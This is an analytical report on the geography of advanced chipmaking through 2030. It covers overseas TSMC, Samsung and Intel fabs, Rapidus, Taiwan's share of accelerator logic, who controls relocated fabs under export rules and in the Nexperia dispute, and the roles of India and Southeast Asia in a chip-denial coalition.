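Most leading-edge chips will probably still come from Taiwan and South Korea in 2030. TSMC has made 4 nm-class chips in Arizona since late 2024, and Samsung is preparing to make 2 nm chips in Texas, but TSMC plans more than twice as many new plants in Taiwan as abroad. Taiwan will probably make at least four-fifths of the logic dies for AI accelerators in 2028 and about three-quarters in 2030. But accelerators need relatively few wafers, so the American fabs could make many of these dies if other customers gave up their production capacity there.

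### The overseas fabs

| Fab | Process | Wafers per month, planned | Volume production | Main public grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 4 nm-class | 50,000 with the second fab | Since late 2024 | Up to $6.6 billion for the first three fabs |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 3 nm | Included above | Third quarter of 2027 | Included above |
| TSMC Arizona, third | 2 nm and 1.6 nm-class | – | By the end of the decade | Included above |
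| Samsung Taylor, first | 2 nm | About 50,000 | 2027 | Up to $4.7 billion, plus $250 million from Texas |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first | 12 to 28 nm | 55,000 | Since late 2024 | Up to ¥476 billion |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second | 3 nm | – | 2028 | Up to ¥732 billion |
| TSMC Dresden | 12 to 28 nm | 40,000 | Late 2027 | €5 billion |

The Arizona and Texas fabs and the second Kumamoto fab can make, or will be able to make, dies for leading accelerators. The first Kumamoto fab and the Dresden fab use processes that are too old for this. They mainly serve makers of cars, image sensors and industrial equipment, although they could make a simple inference chip like Groq's first one.

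TSMC's first Arizona fab has yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Apple is getting more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and Nvidia began making Blackwell dies there in 2025.

TSMC (2022) planned to start 3 nm production at the second fab in 2026 and later postponed it to 2028. It then brought the date forward to 2027, as Construction Owners' *TSMC expands Arizona footprint with new land purchase* reported. Engineers are now installing the equipment, and chief executive C.C. Wei expects production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's account of TSMC's October investor call.

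TSMC's planned spending in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in the plan and credits a January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, credits demand from American customers. The $6.6 billion in U.S. grants probably mattered less than either, since it is only 2.5% of the planned spending. Producing abroad doesn't cost TSMC very much. The company estimates that overseas fabs will reduce its gross margin, currently about 66%, by about 2 percentage points in 2026 and 3 to 4 points in later years.

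The $265 billion is a poor guide to what will exist by 2030. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date. Four more plants should open in the 2030s, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Brown on the engineering site Electronics360.

TSMC originally planned to make 6 and 7 nm chips at its second fab in Kumamoto, which it hoped to open by the end of 2027. It has since switched the fab to 3 nm and expects volume production in 2028. Japan will then be able to make dies for leading accelerators whether or not its own company, Rapidus, succeeds.

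### Samsung in Texas

Samsung began building its Taylor fab in 2022 and hoped to open it in the second half of 2024. Construction stalled because the company had poor yields and no committed customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. The US government reduced Samsung's grant from as much as $6.4 billion to $4.745 billion when the project shrank.

A July 2025 contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip, worth $16.5 billion over eight years, revived Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas. Trial runs could begin in mid-to-late December 2026 and AI6 production in the second half of 2027, according to the Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026). Samsung plans to start production at a second Taylor fab in 2030.

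Samsung no longer seems to lack customers. *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins* (Wang, 2026) describes a fab with no free capacity. Samsung told investors in October that it expected more than twice as many 2 nm orders in 2026 as in 2025, some of them from large cloud companies (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*). *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) mentions a possible order from Broadcom. That order would matter more to AI developers than Tesla's chips, which are partly for self-driving cars, because Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs.

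Yield is the larger doubt. Tom's Hardware puts Samsung's 2 nm yield near 55% but does not give a die size. If that figure is for a phone chip of about 100 mm², the yield formula used earlier for SMIC implies that only 9% (0.55⁴) of 400 mm² dies would work, and under 1% of 800 mm² dies. Practice would raise these yields, and some defective dies could be salvaged, but a 55% yield on small chips would still be far too low for large accelerators.

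### How far Arizona trails Taiwan

| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm-class | 2022 | Late 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| 3 nm | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 | Nearly 5 years |
| 2 nm | Late 2025 | By the end of the decade | Up to 5 years |
| 1.4 nm-class | 2028, planned | No date | – |

The 2 nm gap may be smaller than TSMC's cautious date suggests. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment will start arriving at the third fab in September 2027. At the second fab, TSMC is allowing a little under a year between the first equipment and volume production. At the same pace, the third fab would reach volume production in the second half of 2028, less than three years behind Taiwan. A new process often takes longer, so 2029 seems more likely.

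Accelerators also lag behind phones in adopting new processes. Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator in 2026, uses a 3 nm process that TSMC introduced in 2022. When Arizona starts making 3 nm chips in 2027, it will have the process that current accelerators use, despite being a generation behind Taiwan. This match may not last long, because Nvidia reportedly plans to move to a 1.6 nm-class process in 2028.

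Samsung is moving its newest technology abroad faster. It started making 2 nm chips in South Korea in 2025, so its plant in Taylor, Texas, should be only about two years behind. The Taylor plant will use an improved version of the process.

### Intel

Intel is the only American company that makes leading-edge logic. In late 2025 it began volume production in Arizona on 18A, its 2 nm-class process. In 18A chips, the gate that switches each transistor's current surrounds the channel on all sides, and power arrives through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC's 2 nm process also uses gates that surround the channel, but it doesn't deliver power through the back.

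Intel has had more trouble finding customers than developing manufacturing processes. Its own processors took up most of the early capacity of its 18A process. Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to use 18A, but neither had announced a large accelerator order by the end of 2025. Intel's foundry business lost more than $10 billion that year. In July 2025 Intel warned that it might pause or abandon its next process, 14A, if it could not find a major outside customer. In January 2026 chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said he expected customers to make firm decisions about 14A between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027.

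The US government has a strong interest in keeping Intel going. It took a stake of about 10% in the company in August 2025, mostly by converting grants into shares. Intel has also moved earlier than TSMC to ASML's newest EUV machines, whose larger aperture lets them print finer features. TSMC plans to adopt them in 2030, and Wei told investors that waiting would not put it at a disadvantage. That is easy to believe, because TSMC has usually produced good chips in volume before its rivals while using older tools.

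For now, Intel is a useful backup for the United States. It has EUV machines, trained engineers and its own packaging, so in an emergency it could make accelerators without Taiwan. But a customer would first have to redesign its chip for Intel's process, which would probably take at least a year or two.

### Rapidus

Japan is trying to create a leading-edge chipmaker from scratch. Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other large companies founded Rapidus in 2022, and the Japanese government has supported it with $15 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Rapidus licensed its 2 nm technology from IBM, which develops processes but no longer runs its own factories.

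Rapidus made quick progress at first, starting its pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and showing working 2 nm transistors about three months later. According to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026), the company had EUV lithography running and 60 potential customers by July 2026, but none had committed to buying in volume.

A processor also needs SRAM, the fast memory built into the chip. Each bit usually takes six closely matched transistors. At that rate, the 50-megabyte cache in Nvidia's H100 contains about 2.4 billion transistors. A fab that can make good individual transistors may still be unable to make them this uniformly. Rapidus needed working SRAM by summer 2026 to stay on schedule and had not produced any by November, according to AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026), an automated digest of press reports. Shilov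 (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, also considered the 2027 target at risk.

Rapidus responded that it was still aiming for mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028) (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). On 3 December it postponed production of chips for AI data centres until fiscal 2028 or later, but kept the original date for standard chips used in products such as cars and robots (Faisal, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, 2026).

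Rapidus attributes the delay to customers' rising demands. The faster chips need their own process design kit (the rules and models that designers use to fit a chip to a factory), which is taking longer than planned. *Nikkei* also mentions problems with stable production and slow progress on memory cells, so customers' demands and technical trouble probably both contributed.

Rapidus has a proven partner in IBM, long-term public funding and a market in which TSMC can't meet demand. Customers that TSMC turns away might accept lower yields for a while. But Rapidus has never mass-produced a chip, and IBM can't teach it to run a large factory at a profit. TSMC developed that skill over decades, and Samsung still struggles with 2 nm yields despite long experience. Rapidus will probably ship some 2 nm chips by the end of 2028, but is unlikely to make accelerators in large numbers before 2030. Accelerator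 production in Japan is more likely to come from TSMC's second Kumamoto fab.

### Taiwan's share in 2028 and 2030

Forecasts of Taiwan's share vary because they measure different things. In 2024 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, forecast that between 2022 and 2032 Taiwan's share of world capacity for logic below 10 nm would fall from 69% to 47%, South Korea's would fall from 31% to 9%, and the United States' would rise from zero to 28%. In January 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said he expected capacity at 5 nm and below to be split 85 to 15 between Taiwan and the United States in 2030, and 80 to 20 in 2036. TSMC has said that Arizona will eventually have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below, without saying when.

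A straight line between the two ends of the 2024 forecast puts Taiwan's share at 56% in 2028 and 51% in 2030. The real figures will probably be somewhat higher, because Intel has since postponed its Ohio fabs to 2030 or later and cancelled one in Germany, while TSMC has kept adding capacity at home. TSMC plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. It also expects to more than double its annual 2 nm capacity in 2027, all of which will still be in Taiwan that year. Another 3 nm fab in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

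Taiwan's share of accelerator logic is higher than its share of all advanced chips because TSMC makes about 90% of accelerator logic. If TSMC keeps that share and Kung's ratio applies to its fabs, Taiwan will make 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%, of accelerator logic in 2030. In 2028, with only two or three Arizona fabs running, Taiwan might have 90–95% of TSMC's advanced capacity.

| Taiwan's estimated share | 2028 | 2030 |
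|---|---|---|
| World logic capacity below 10 nm | 55–65% | 50–60% |
| Logic dies for AI accelerators | 80–85% | 70–80% |

These ranges would be too high if Samsung or Intel won a large accelerator order, or if TSMC gave accelerators priority in Arizona. The small scale of the American fabs limits how far off the 2028 figures could be. At full output, the first two Arizona fabs and the first Taylor fab would process 100,000 wafers a month, about 7% of the 1.4 million SEMI forecasts for world capacity at 7 nm and below.

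### Could a coalition do without Taiwan?

New fabs in the United States and Japan do not add necessary members to a coalition, because it already needs both countries for chipmaking tools and materials. They could, however, make Taiwan less important to the members' own supply. Intel's fab in Ireland, which has used EUV since 2023, might make Ireland a necessary member, depending on who controls the fab.

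A wafer fits about 66 logic dies of the size Nvidia uses, and most of its current accelerators need two. If 60% of the dies are usable, including salvaged ones, each wafer provides enough for about 20 accelerators. At that rate, the 5.9 million accelerators Nvidia is making in 2026 need about 25,000 wafers a month, half of what TSMC planned for its first two Arizona fabs.

If Taiwan's supply stopped, Arizona could in principle make as many accelerators as Nvidia makes now. That would require Apple, AMD and other customers to give up half the capacity, and the second fab to reach full output, probably in 2028 or 2029. The dies would also need packaging outside Taiwan, which is unlikely to be available on that scale before 2029 or 2030. By then, AI companies will want many more accelerators than they buy today. Losing Taiwan would still be a severe shock, but it would no longer cut off almost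 all of the coalition members' new chips.

A fab in Arizona can supply coalition members, but it does not stop a fab in Taiwan from selling to China. If Huawei could buy from TSMC and close the ninefold gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory that Epoch AI expects in 2028, its output using Chinese memory could rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents to as many as 9 million, provided the memory was fast enough. A coalition trying to keep China well behind will therefore still need Taiwan as a member, even if the other members no longer need its chips. If Taiwan did not cooperate, a Dutch embargo on EUV parts and service would weaken its chipmaking only slowly.

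Samsung's move to Texas does even less to reduce a coalition's need for South Korea. It needs South Korea mainly for memory, and Samsung will make only logic chips at its Taylor plant. Samsung's South Korean fabs will also still be able to make advanced logic for any customer the South Korean government allows.

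## Who controls a relocated fab, its host state or the firm's home state?

The host state can usually decide who runs a fab and where its chips go, but it cannot make the owner or foreign suppliers keep supporting the plant. The United States could probably keep TSMC's Arizona fabs running for a few years against Taiwan's wishes. But it would gain no control over the larger group of fabs in Taiwan, so Taiwan and South Korea will still matter to a coalition after their firms expand abroad.

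### What each government can do

A host state's laws cover a fab's land, staff and exports. The United States can require an export licence for a chip made in Arizona, whoever owns the fab, and it can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put national security orders ahead of other orders.

Subsidies come with further conditions. Companies that took American CHIPS Act grants agreed not to expand advanced chipmaking significantly in China for ten years, and the US government can reclaim the money if they do. Japan required TSMC to keep its first Kumamoto fab running for at least ten years and to raise output during shortages. A host can also arrange for local companies to own part of the plant. Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10% of TSMC's Dresden fab, but TSMC owns the other 70% and can outvote them.

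The United States is using access to its market to attract more fabs. In early December 2026, President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% on companies that do not build in the country, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). The US Trade Representative separately proposed considering extra duties of up to 25% on South Korean products.

The home state's main power is over technology that has not yet left. Taiwan's government used to let TSMC take a process abroad if it was at least one generation behind the company's newest. In late 2025 officials described a stricter rule, called N-2, that requires a gap of two generations. Large overseas investments also need government approval, which Taiwan can refuse on national security grounds. South Korean companies must get their government's approval, or at least notify it, before they transfer advanced memory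 and logic processes abroad.

The N-2 rule requires TSMC's Arizona fabs to be two generations behind Taiwan, so how much it restricts the company depends on how officials count generations. TSMC will start making 3 nm chips in Arizona in 2027. If its 1.6 nm-class process counts as a generation after 2 nm, Arizona will be two generations behind, and it could also make 2 nm chips once Taiwan starts on 1.4 nm in 2028. If 1.6 nm is only a version of 2 nm, Arizona will be one generation behind and TSMC will need an exception. The rule therefore fits TSMC's existing plans fairly well, but it would give Taiwan a reason to refuse if Washington asked for the newest process.

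Control of a relocated fab depends as much on its workers as on permits. TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan, and in 2024 about half of the roughly 2,200 workers at its Arizona site had come from there. Taiwan could call many of them home, but the American engineers TSMC has already trained would keep what they learned.

### The foreign direct product rule

A third state can intervene if a fab depends on its technology. American export rules normally cover goods in the United States, American goods abroad, and foreign goods in which American parts exceed a set share of the value, often 25%. The foreign direct product rule extends them to some foreign goods that contain no American parts. A seller needs an American licence if two conditions hold:

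1. The product comes directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does.
2. The product is going to a buyer, country or use that the rule names.

The rule has several versions with different lists. The October 2022 controls added versions for advanced computing chips and supercomputers, as Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls* notes. If Huawei orders a processor from a TSMC fab in Taiwan, the order meets both conditions, because the fab uses American etching and deposition machines and the United States has named Huawei as a restricted buyer. TSMC then needs a licence even if the chip never enters the United States.

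Companies obey the US export rule because they need American tools and customers. The rule can stop a sale, but it cannot make a company produce anything or admit inspectors. It also fails when a buyer lies about who the chips are for. TSMC made dies that ended up in Huawei accelerators after an intermediary ordered them.

### South Korean fabs in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. China hosts these plants and South Korea is the firms' home state, but the US government decides how many American tools the plants can get.

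When the United States restricted chipmaking tools for China in October 2022, it gave the two companies a temporary waiver. A year later it made them "validated end users", which let them receive most American equipment without individual licences (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS says VEU program is loophole*, 2025). In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end this status. It planned to grant licences for operating existing fabs, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology (BIS, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). The change took effect on 31 December, and the department expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year (BIS, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, 2025). The plants now need licences even for controlled items from their own parent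 companies (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*).

Just before the deadline, Washington granted Samsung and SK Hynix licences to ship chipmaking tools to China in 2026 (Reuters, *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, 2025). TSMC's older fab in Nanjing also got a licence (Cao, *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*, 2025). The annual licences limit quantities, and the companies must renegotiate them each year.

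SK Hynix tried to bargain for permission to expand its plant in Dalian, China. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, had a half-empty production hall there that dated from 2023, according to Kwon (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구*. Solidigm wanted to fill the hall with American tools and use the income to help build two flash memory plants in New York for about $45 billion. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported in November that Solidigm executives had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August, but that the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, would not agree to more capacity or upgrades. By early December Solidigm had dropped the New York plan and still had no licence for the expansion, according to Lee. In November the two sides were still negotiating the 2027 licence for maintaining the Dalian plant.

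The ban on upgrades is less strict than it sounds. Samsung and SK Hynix are modernising their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory, and Samsung says it is doing so in close cooperation with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). In *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, Wang (2026) reported that the companies were raising their equipment spending in China through 2027. Washington may have allowed some upgrades, or the companies may be using tools that need no American licence.

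The United States has limited the growth of South Korean companies' fabs in China without owning or hosting them. It has not tried to close them, a step that would hurt the companies whose help it wants. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that American policy already puts heavy costs on those companies. China has had little reason to test its powers as host, because seizing the fabs would probably end American support for them.

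### The fight over Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened because it feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, would move technology and production out of Europe.

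| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Dutch economy minister invokes the Goods Availability Act |
| October 2025 | An Amsterdam court suspends Zhang and puts nearly all of Wingtech's shares under an administrator |
| October 2025 | China bans exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants; Nexperia later stops sending them European wafers |
| November 2025 | China lets exports resume; the minister suspends the order |
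| February 2026 | The Amsterdam court keeps its measures in place and orders an investigation |
| May 2026 | Wingtech sues in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of control |
| August 2026 | The Dongguan court freezes about 2.1 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in Chinese subsidiaries |
| November 2026 | Nexperia sues Wingtech and others for $2 billion; the Amsterdam court tells Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims |

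Most of the later dates come from Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, and the $2 billion claim comes from Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

The minister used an old law meant for national emergencies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025). The law let him block or reverse company decisions while ordinary production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The court acted separately, after board members petitioned it. Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but has lost its voting majority, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. A host can therefore take control of a company without confiscating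 it. The United States also had a part in this, since court documents show that American officials had told the Dutch that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave before Nexperia could get an exemption from American restrictions on Wingtech.

China's export ban was effective because about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from an assembly and testing plant in Dongguan. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. A deal between China and the United States then allowed exports to resume, according to IO+'s *Chips shortage averted*. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November and, in the government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), called China's steps a show of goodwill. But the court's measures remained, and Wingtech has not regained control.

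The Dutch headquarters lost control of the Chinese plants in turn. Nexperia accuses their managers of ignoring instructions, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating corporate seals, which in China usually allow whoever holds them to sign for the company. Wingtech says the November ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Breaking the ruling could still cost the company up to €300 million.

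After 14 months, the Dutch side has the headquarters, the wafer fabs in Germany and Britain, and the assembly plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, while the Chinese side has the plants in Dongguan and Wuxi. Court-appointed officials in the Netherlands are now looking for investors. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

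### How long could a cut-off fab run?

No government has seized a leading-edge fab, so the evidence comes from simpler plants and from companies that lost their suppliers.

Nexperia's Dongguan plant took most of a year to replace the European wafers it lost in late October 2025. It brought in larger, 12-inch Chinese wafers at the end of the first quarter of 2026. In July and August it reached risk production, the stage before full reliability testing is complete. Its managers expect the three main product lines to have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

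Ren (2026), writing for Chinese state media in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp*, reports that the Chinese unit says it delivered more than 40 billion chips in the first eleven months. Nexperia used to ship over 100 billion chips a year, so Dongguan's 70% share would have been at least 64 billion over eleven months. On those figures, deliveries fell by more than a third, and some of the remaining chips probably came from stock. An advanced fab would do worse, because many Chinese companies can make wafers for simple transistors but none can replace TSMC's newest processes.

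Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, is closer to the worst case. In autumn 2018 it lost its American tool suppliers and its Taiwanese technology partner, UMC, within days of each other. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2019 that it would stop production that March, about four months after the cut-off. An established fab might last longer, since Jinhua had not yet started volume production. But when a single toolmaker, Hanmi, withdrew its engineers from SK Hynix, the company feared that production of its main products would stop within weeks or months. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that nobody could run the company by force, because its fabs need constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, parts and software. Liu had a motive to say this, since he wanted to deter an invasion, but the other cases support his claim.

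An Arizona fab would be in a much better position. Its machines come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, so if Taiwan alone withdrew, the toolmakers could keep servicing them. The recipes, which set the gases, temperatures and timing for each step, are already in use there, though TSMC's local engineers would have to keep adjusting them without help from Taiwan.

| Who withdraws from an Arizona fab | Likely result |
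|---|---|
| TSMC and Taiwan | Lower output for some months, then several years of existing products but no new process |
| The main toolmakers | Falling output within weeks or months |
| Both | Little production after a year |

These are rough estimates, and the first assumes that most American staff stay and that customers can still get masks for their chips. The United States could eventually put Intel in charge, but Intel would need time to learn TSMC's process or convert the fab to its own.

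### Location, know-how and coalition membership

Nexperia is good evidence that location decides who controls a plant in a dispute. The Dutch authorities could replace the management in Nijmegen, but local managers kept control of the plants in China, where Dutch court orders have had little effect. Dalian and Jinhua are good evidence that a plant's future depends on whoever supplies its technology. For a coalition, location probably matters more than technology supply for the first two or three years, provided the toolmakers side with the host. After that, a fab without new processes would fall behind, although an ageing 3 nm fab could still make accelerators as good as Nvidia's 2026 models.

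If control of a fab depends on its location, the United States could keep Arizona's chips for the coalition even if Taiwan refused to join. But Taiwan would control its own, much larger group of fabs, and could let them sell to outsiders. If control depends on know-how, Taiwan could also hold back the fabs in Arizona and Japan. In both cases, a coalition trying to keep China well behind needs Taiwan's cooperation.

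Taiwan can cooperate without signing an agreement, as TSMC's break with Huawei in 2020 showed. As TSMC invests more in Arizona, it has more to lose by defying the US government, so the foreign direct product rule should become more effective. A denial coalition might therefore need only TSMC's compliance and Taiwan's tacit consent. Tracking chips requires more than tacit consent, because inspectors need the Taiwanese government's permission to enter fabs there.

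South Korea's participation is harder to replace. SK Hynix's Indiana plant will depend on memory dies from South Korea, so controlling the plant would be worth little without them. South Korea is also exposed to China, which hosts South Korean memory plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. If South Korea joined an embargo on memory, China could block exports from those plants, much as it blocked Nexperia's exports. A coalition might have to offer compensation for the plants to get a firm commitment from Seoul.

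If the host state controls a relocated fab, TSMC's second Kumamoto fab will give a coalition another reason to include Japan. Germany's new fab in Dresden uses older processes, so it gives a coalition a much weaker reason to include Germany.

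## Will India, the Gulf states or Southeast Asia become necessary members?

None of these states is likely to become a necessary member before the mid-2030s. A state is necessary only if its refusal to take part would leave outsiders a complete route to advanced AI chips. India, the Gulf states and Southeast Asia do not make leading-edge logic or the memory dies in HBM, and their planned plants depend on tools from states a coalition already needs. Malaysia and Singapore come closest, because foreign companies are moving advanced packaging and HBM stacking there. Several of these states matter sooner as trade routes and hosts of data centres, but if one refused to take part, a coalition could stop selling it chips.

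### India's first plants

India had no commercial chip plant in 2021. By July 2026 its government had approved 12, according to PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, a notice on the prime minister's website. Nine are packaging plants, and the other three are fabs for silicon chips, silicon carbide power chips and micro-LED displays. Five of the 12 were in production by September, according to IANS's *India goes for big push towards self-reliance in semiconductors* (2026).

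Only the silicon fab could make processors. Tata Electronics is building it at Dholera, in Gujarat, with technology from Taiwan's PSMC. The government approved it in February 2024 with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month (PMINDIA). Tata first hoped to produce chips by the end of 2026, but the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, now expects the first wafer in 2028 (Hindustan Times, *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028*, 2026). The fab will also reportedly start at 90 nm, a simpler process from the early 2000s, instead of the 28 nm Tata had promised (Hsiao, *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, 2026).

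Even 28 nm is too coarse for the processor in a modern accelerator. The most useful accelerator part Dholera could make is probably the interposer, which old machines can print. Chinese companies can almost certainly make their own interposers, so India's refusal to join would give outsiders little they don't already have. The fab will also need foreign materials. Sumitomo Chemical of Japan will supply photoresists and cleaning chemicals, according to webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026).

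Micron's $2.75 billion plant at Sanand, also in Gujarat, is closer to the AI supply chain. It turns finished DRAM and flash wafers from Micron's other sites into memory products, and at full capacity it could handle up to 10% of the company's output, according to TrendForce. In February 2026 S. Krishnan, a senior Indian official, said Micron would also work on HBM (India Shipping News, *Micron to start production at Gujarat ATMP facility by Feb-end*). Micron (2026) did not mention HBM when it opened the plant. It described the work as conventional assembly and testing, and said it planned to develop advanced packaging in the United States. If India left a coalition, Micron would lose some packaging capacity, but outsiders would gain no source of memory dies.

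| Plant | Product | Planned capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tata and PSMC, Dholera | Logic chips, 28–110 nm | 50,000 wafers a month | Under construction |
| Micron, Sanand | Packaged DRAM and flash | Hundreds of millions of chips in 2027 | Open since February |
| Kaynes, Sanand | Packaged power and industrial chips | – | Open since March |
| CG Semi, Sanand | Packaged chips for cars and industry | 4 billion a year | Open since July |
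| Tata, Assam | Packaged chips for cars and phones | 15.6 billion a year | Probably starting production |
| SiCSem, Odisha | Silicon carbide power chips | 96 million a year | Approved |
| 3D Glass Solutions, Odisha | Glass substrates and 3D packages | 13,200 3D modules a year | Under construction since April |
| Crystal Matrix, Dholera | Micro-LED displays | – | Approved in May |

The other four plants package ordinary chips. The government approved one of them, in Surat, together with Crystal Matrix's plant (Business Today, *Cabinet clears two new semiconductor units in Dholera, Surat*, 2026). The capacities for CG Semi and Tata's Assam plant come from the India Semiconductor Mission, the agency that runs the programme, and the silicon carbide capacities come from India Briefing's *Setting Up a Semiconductor Fabrication Plant in India*. CG Semi is starting at 200 million chips a year, far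 below its target (Stan, *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*, 2026).

The plant in Odisha that will make 3D packages is the most relevant to AI, and the India Semiconductor Mission promotes it as a boost to AI. But it will make only 13,200 modules a year, a tiny number compared with the 5.9 million accelerators Nvidia is making in 2026.

### India's plans for finer chips

In January 2026 Vaishnaw described a roadmap to 3 nm and 2 nm chips, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says India is on course* (2026). Outlook Business' *India Targets 2nm Chip Manufacturing by 2035 Under Semicon 2.0* gives the target dates as 2032 for 3 nm and 2035 for 2 nm. A later version was more modest and aimed to develop 7 nm to 3 nm processes over the next eight years, or by about 2034, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Semicon 2.0 to target 7nm-3nm chip technologies*.

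The government's own policy think tank, NITI Aayog, recommends a less ambitious plan. Its *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026) advises India to "pivot away from the catch-up game in the foundry race" and concentrate on packaging, older processes and power chips. The plan includes one fab at 14 to 7 nm, which would serve strategic national needs and open between 2032 and 2036.

The think tank's plan fits the available money better. NITI Aayog puts the cost of a 3 nm fab at more than $15 billion. India's second chip programme, Semicon 2.0, has a budget of 1.275 trillion rupees, or roughly $14 billion, which also has to pay for chip design, materials, research and training. Yadav (2026) reported in *India's Semiconductor Mission 2.0* that the government wants the programme to fund four or five more fabs. Private investors would share the cost of a 3 nm fab, but India would also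 need a new technology partner, because PSMC does not make leading-edge logic.

India has about a fifth of the world's chip design engineers. They could help an outsider design a better accelerator, but the outsider would still need somewhere to make it.

### Southeast Asia's factories

Southeast Asia has a much larger chip industry than India. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging. Singapore's government says the country makes about a tenth of the world's chips and a fifth of the world's chipmaking equipment. Vietnam has Intel's largest assembly and test site and a newer Amkor plant, and the Philippines assembles chips for companies such as Texas Instruments.

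Most of these chips are ordinary, though an accelerator's circuit board needs many of them for power and control. The region's wafer fabs also use older processes. UMC's newest Singapore fab makes 22 and 28 nm chips, and Micron's fabs there make flash memory, which is too slow to replace HBM. Viettel, a telecoms company owned by Vietnam's military, began building the country's first fab in January 2026 and planned trial production by the end of 2027.

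| Activity | Main places | Role in accelerators | Time to replace elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assembly and testing | Malaysia, Philippines, Vietnam | Power and control chips | 1–3 years |
| Substrates | Malaysia | Boards under large processors | 2–4 years |
| Advanced packaging | Malaysia | Joining logic to HBM, on Intel's EMIB lines | 2–3 years |
| HBM stacking | Singapore, from 2027 | Micron's memory | 2–3 years |
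| Building chipmaking tools | Singapore, Malaysia | Etching and deposition machines | 1–3 years |

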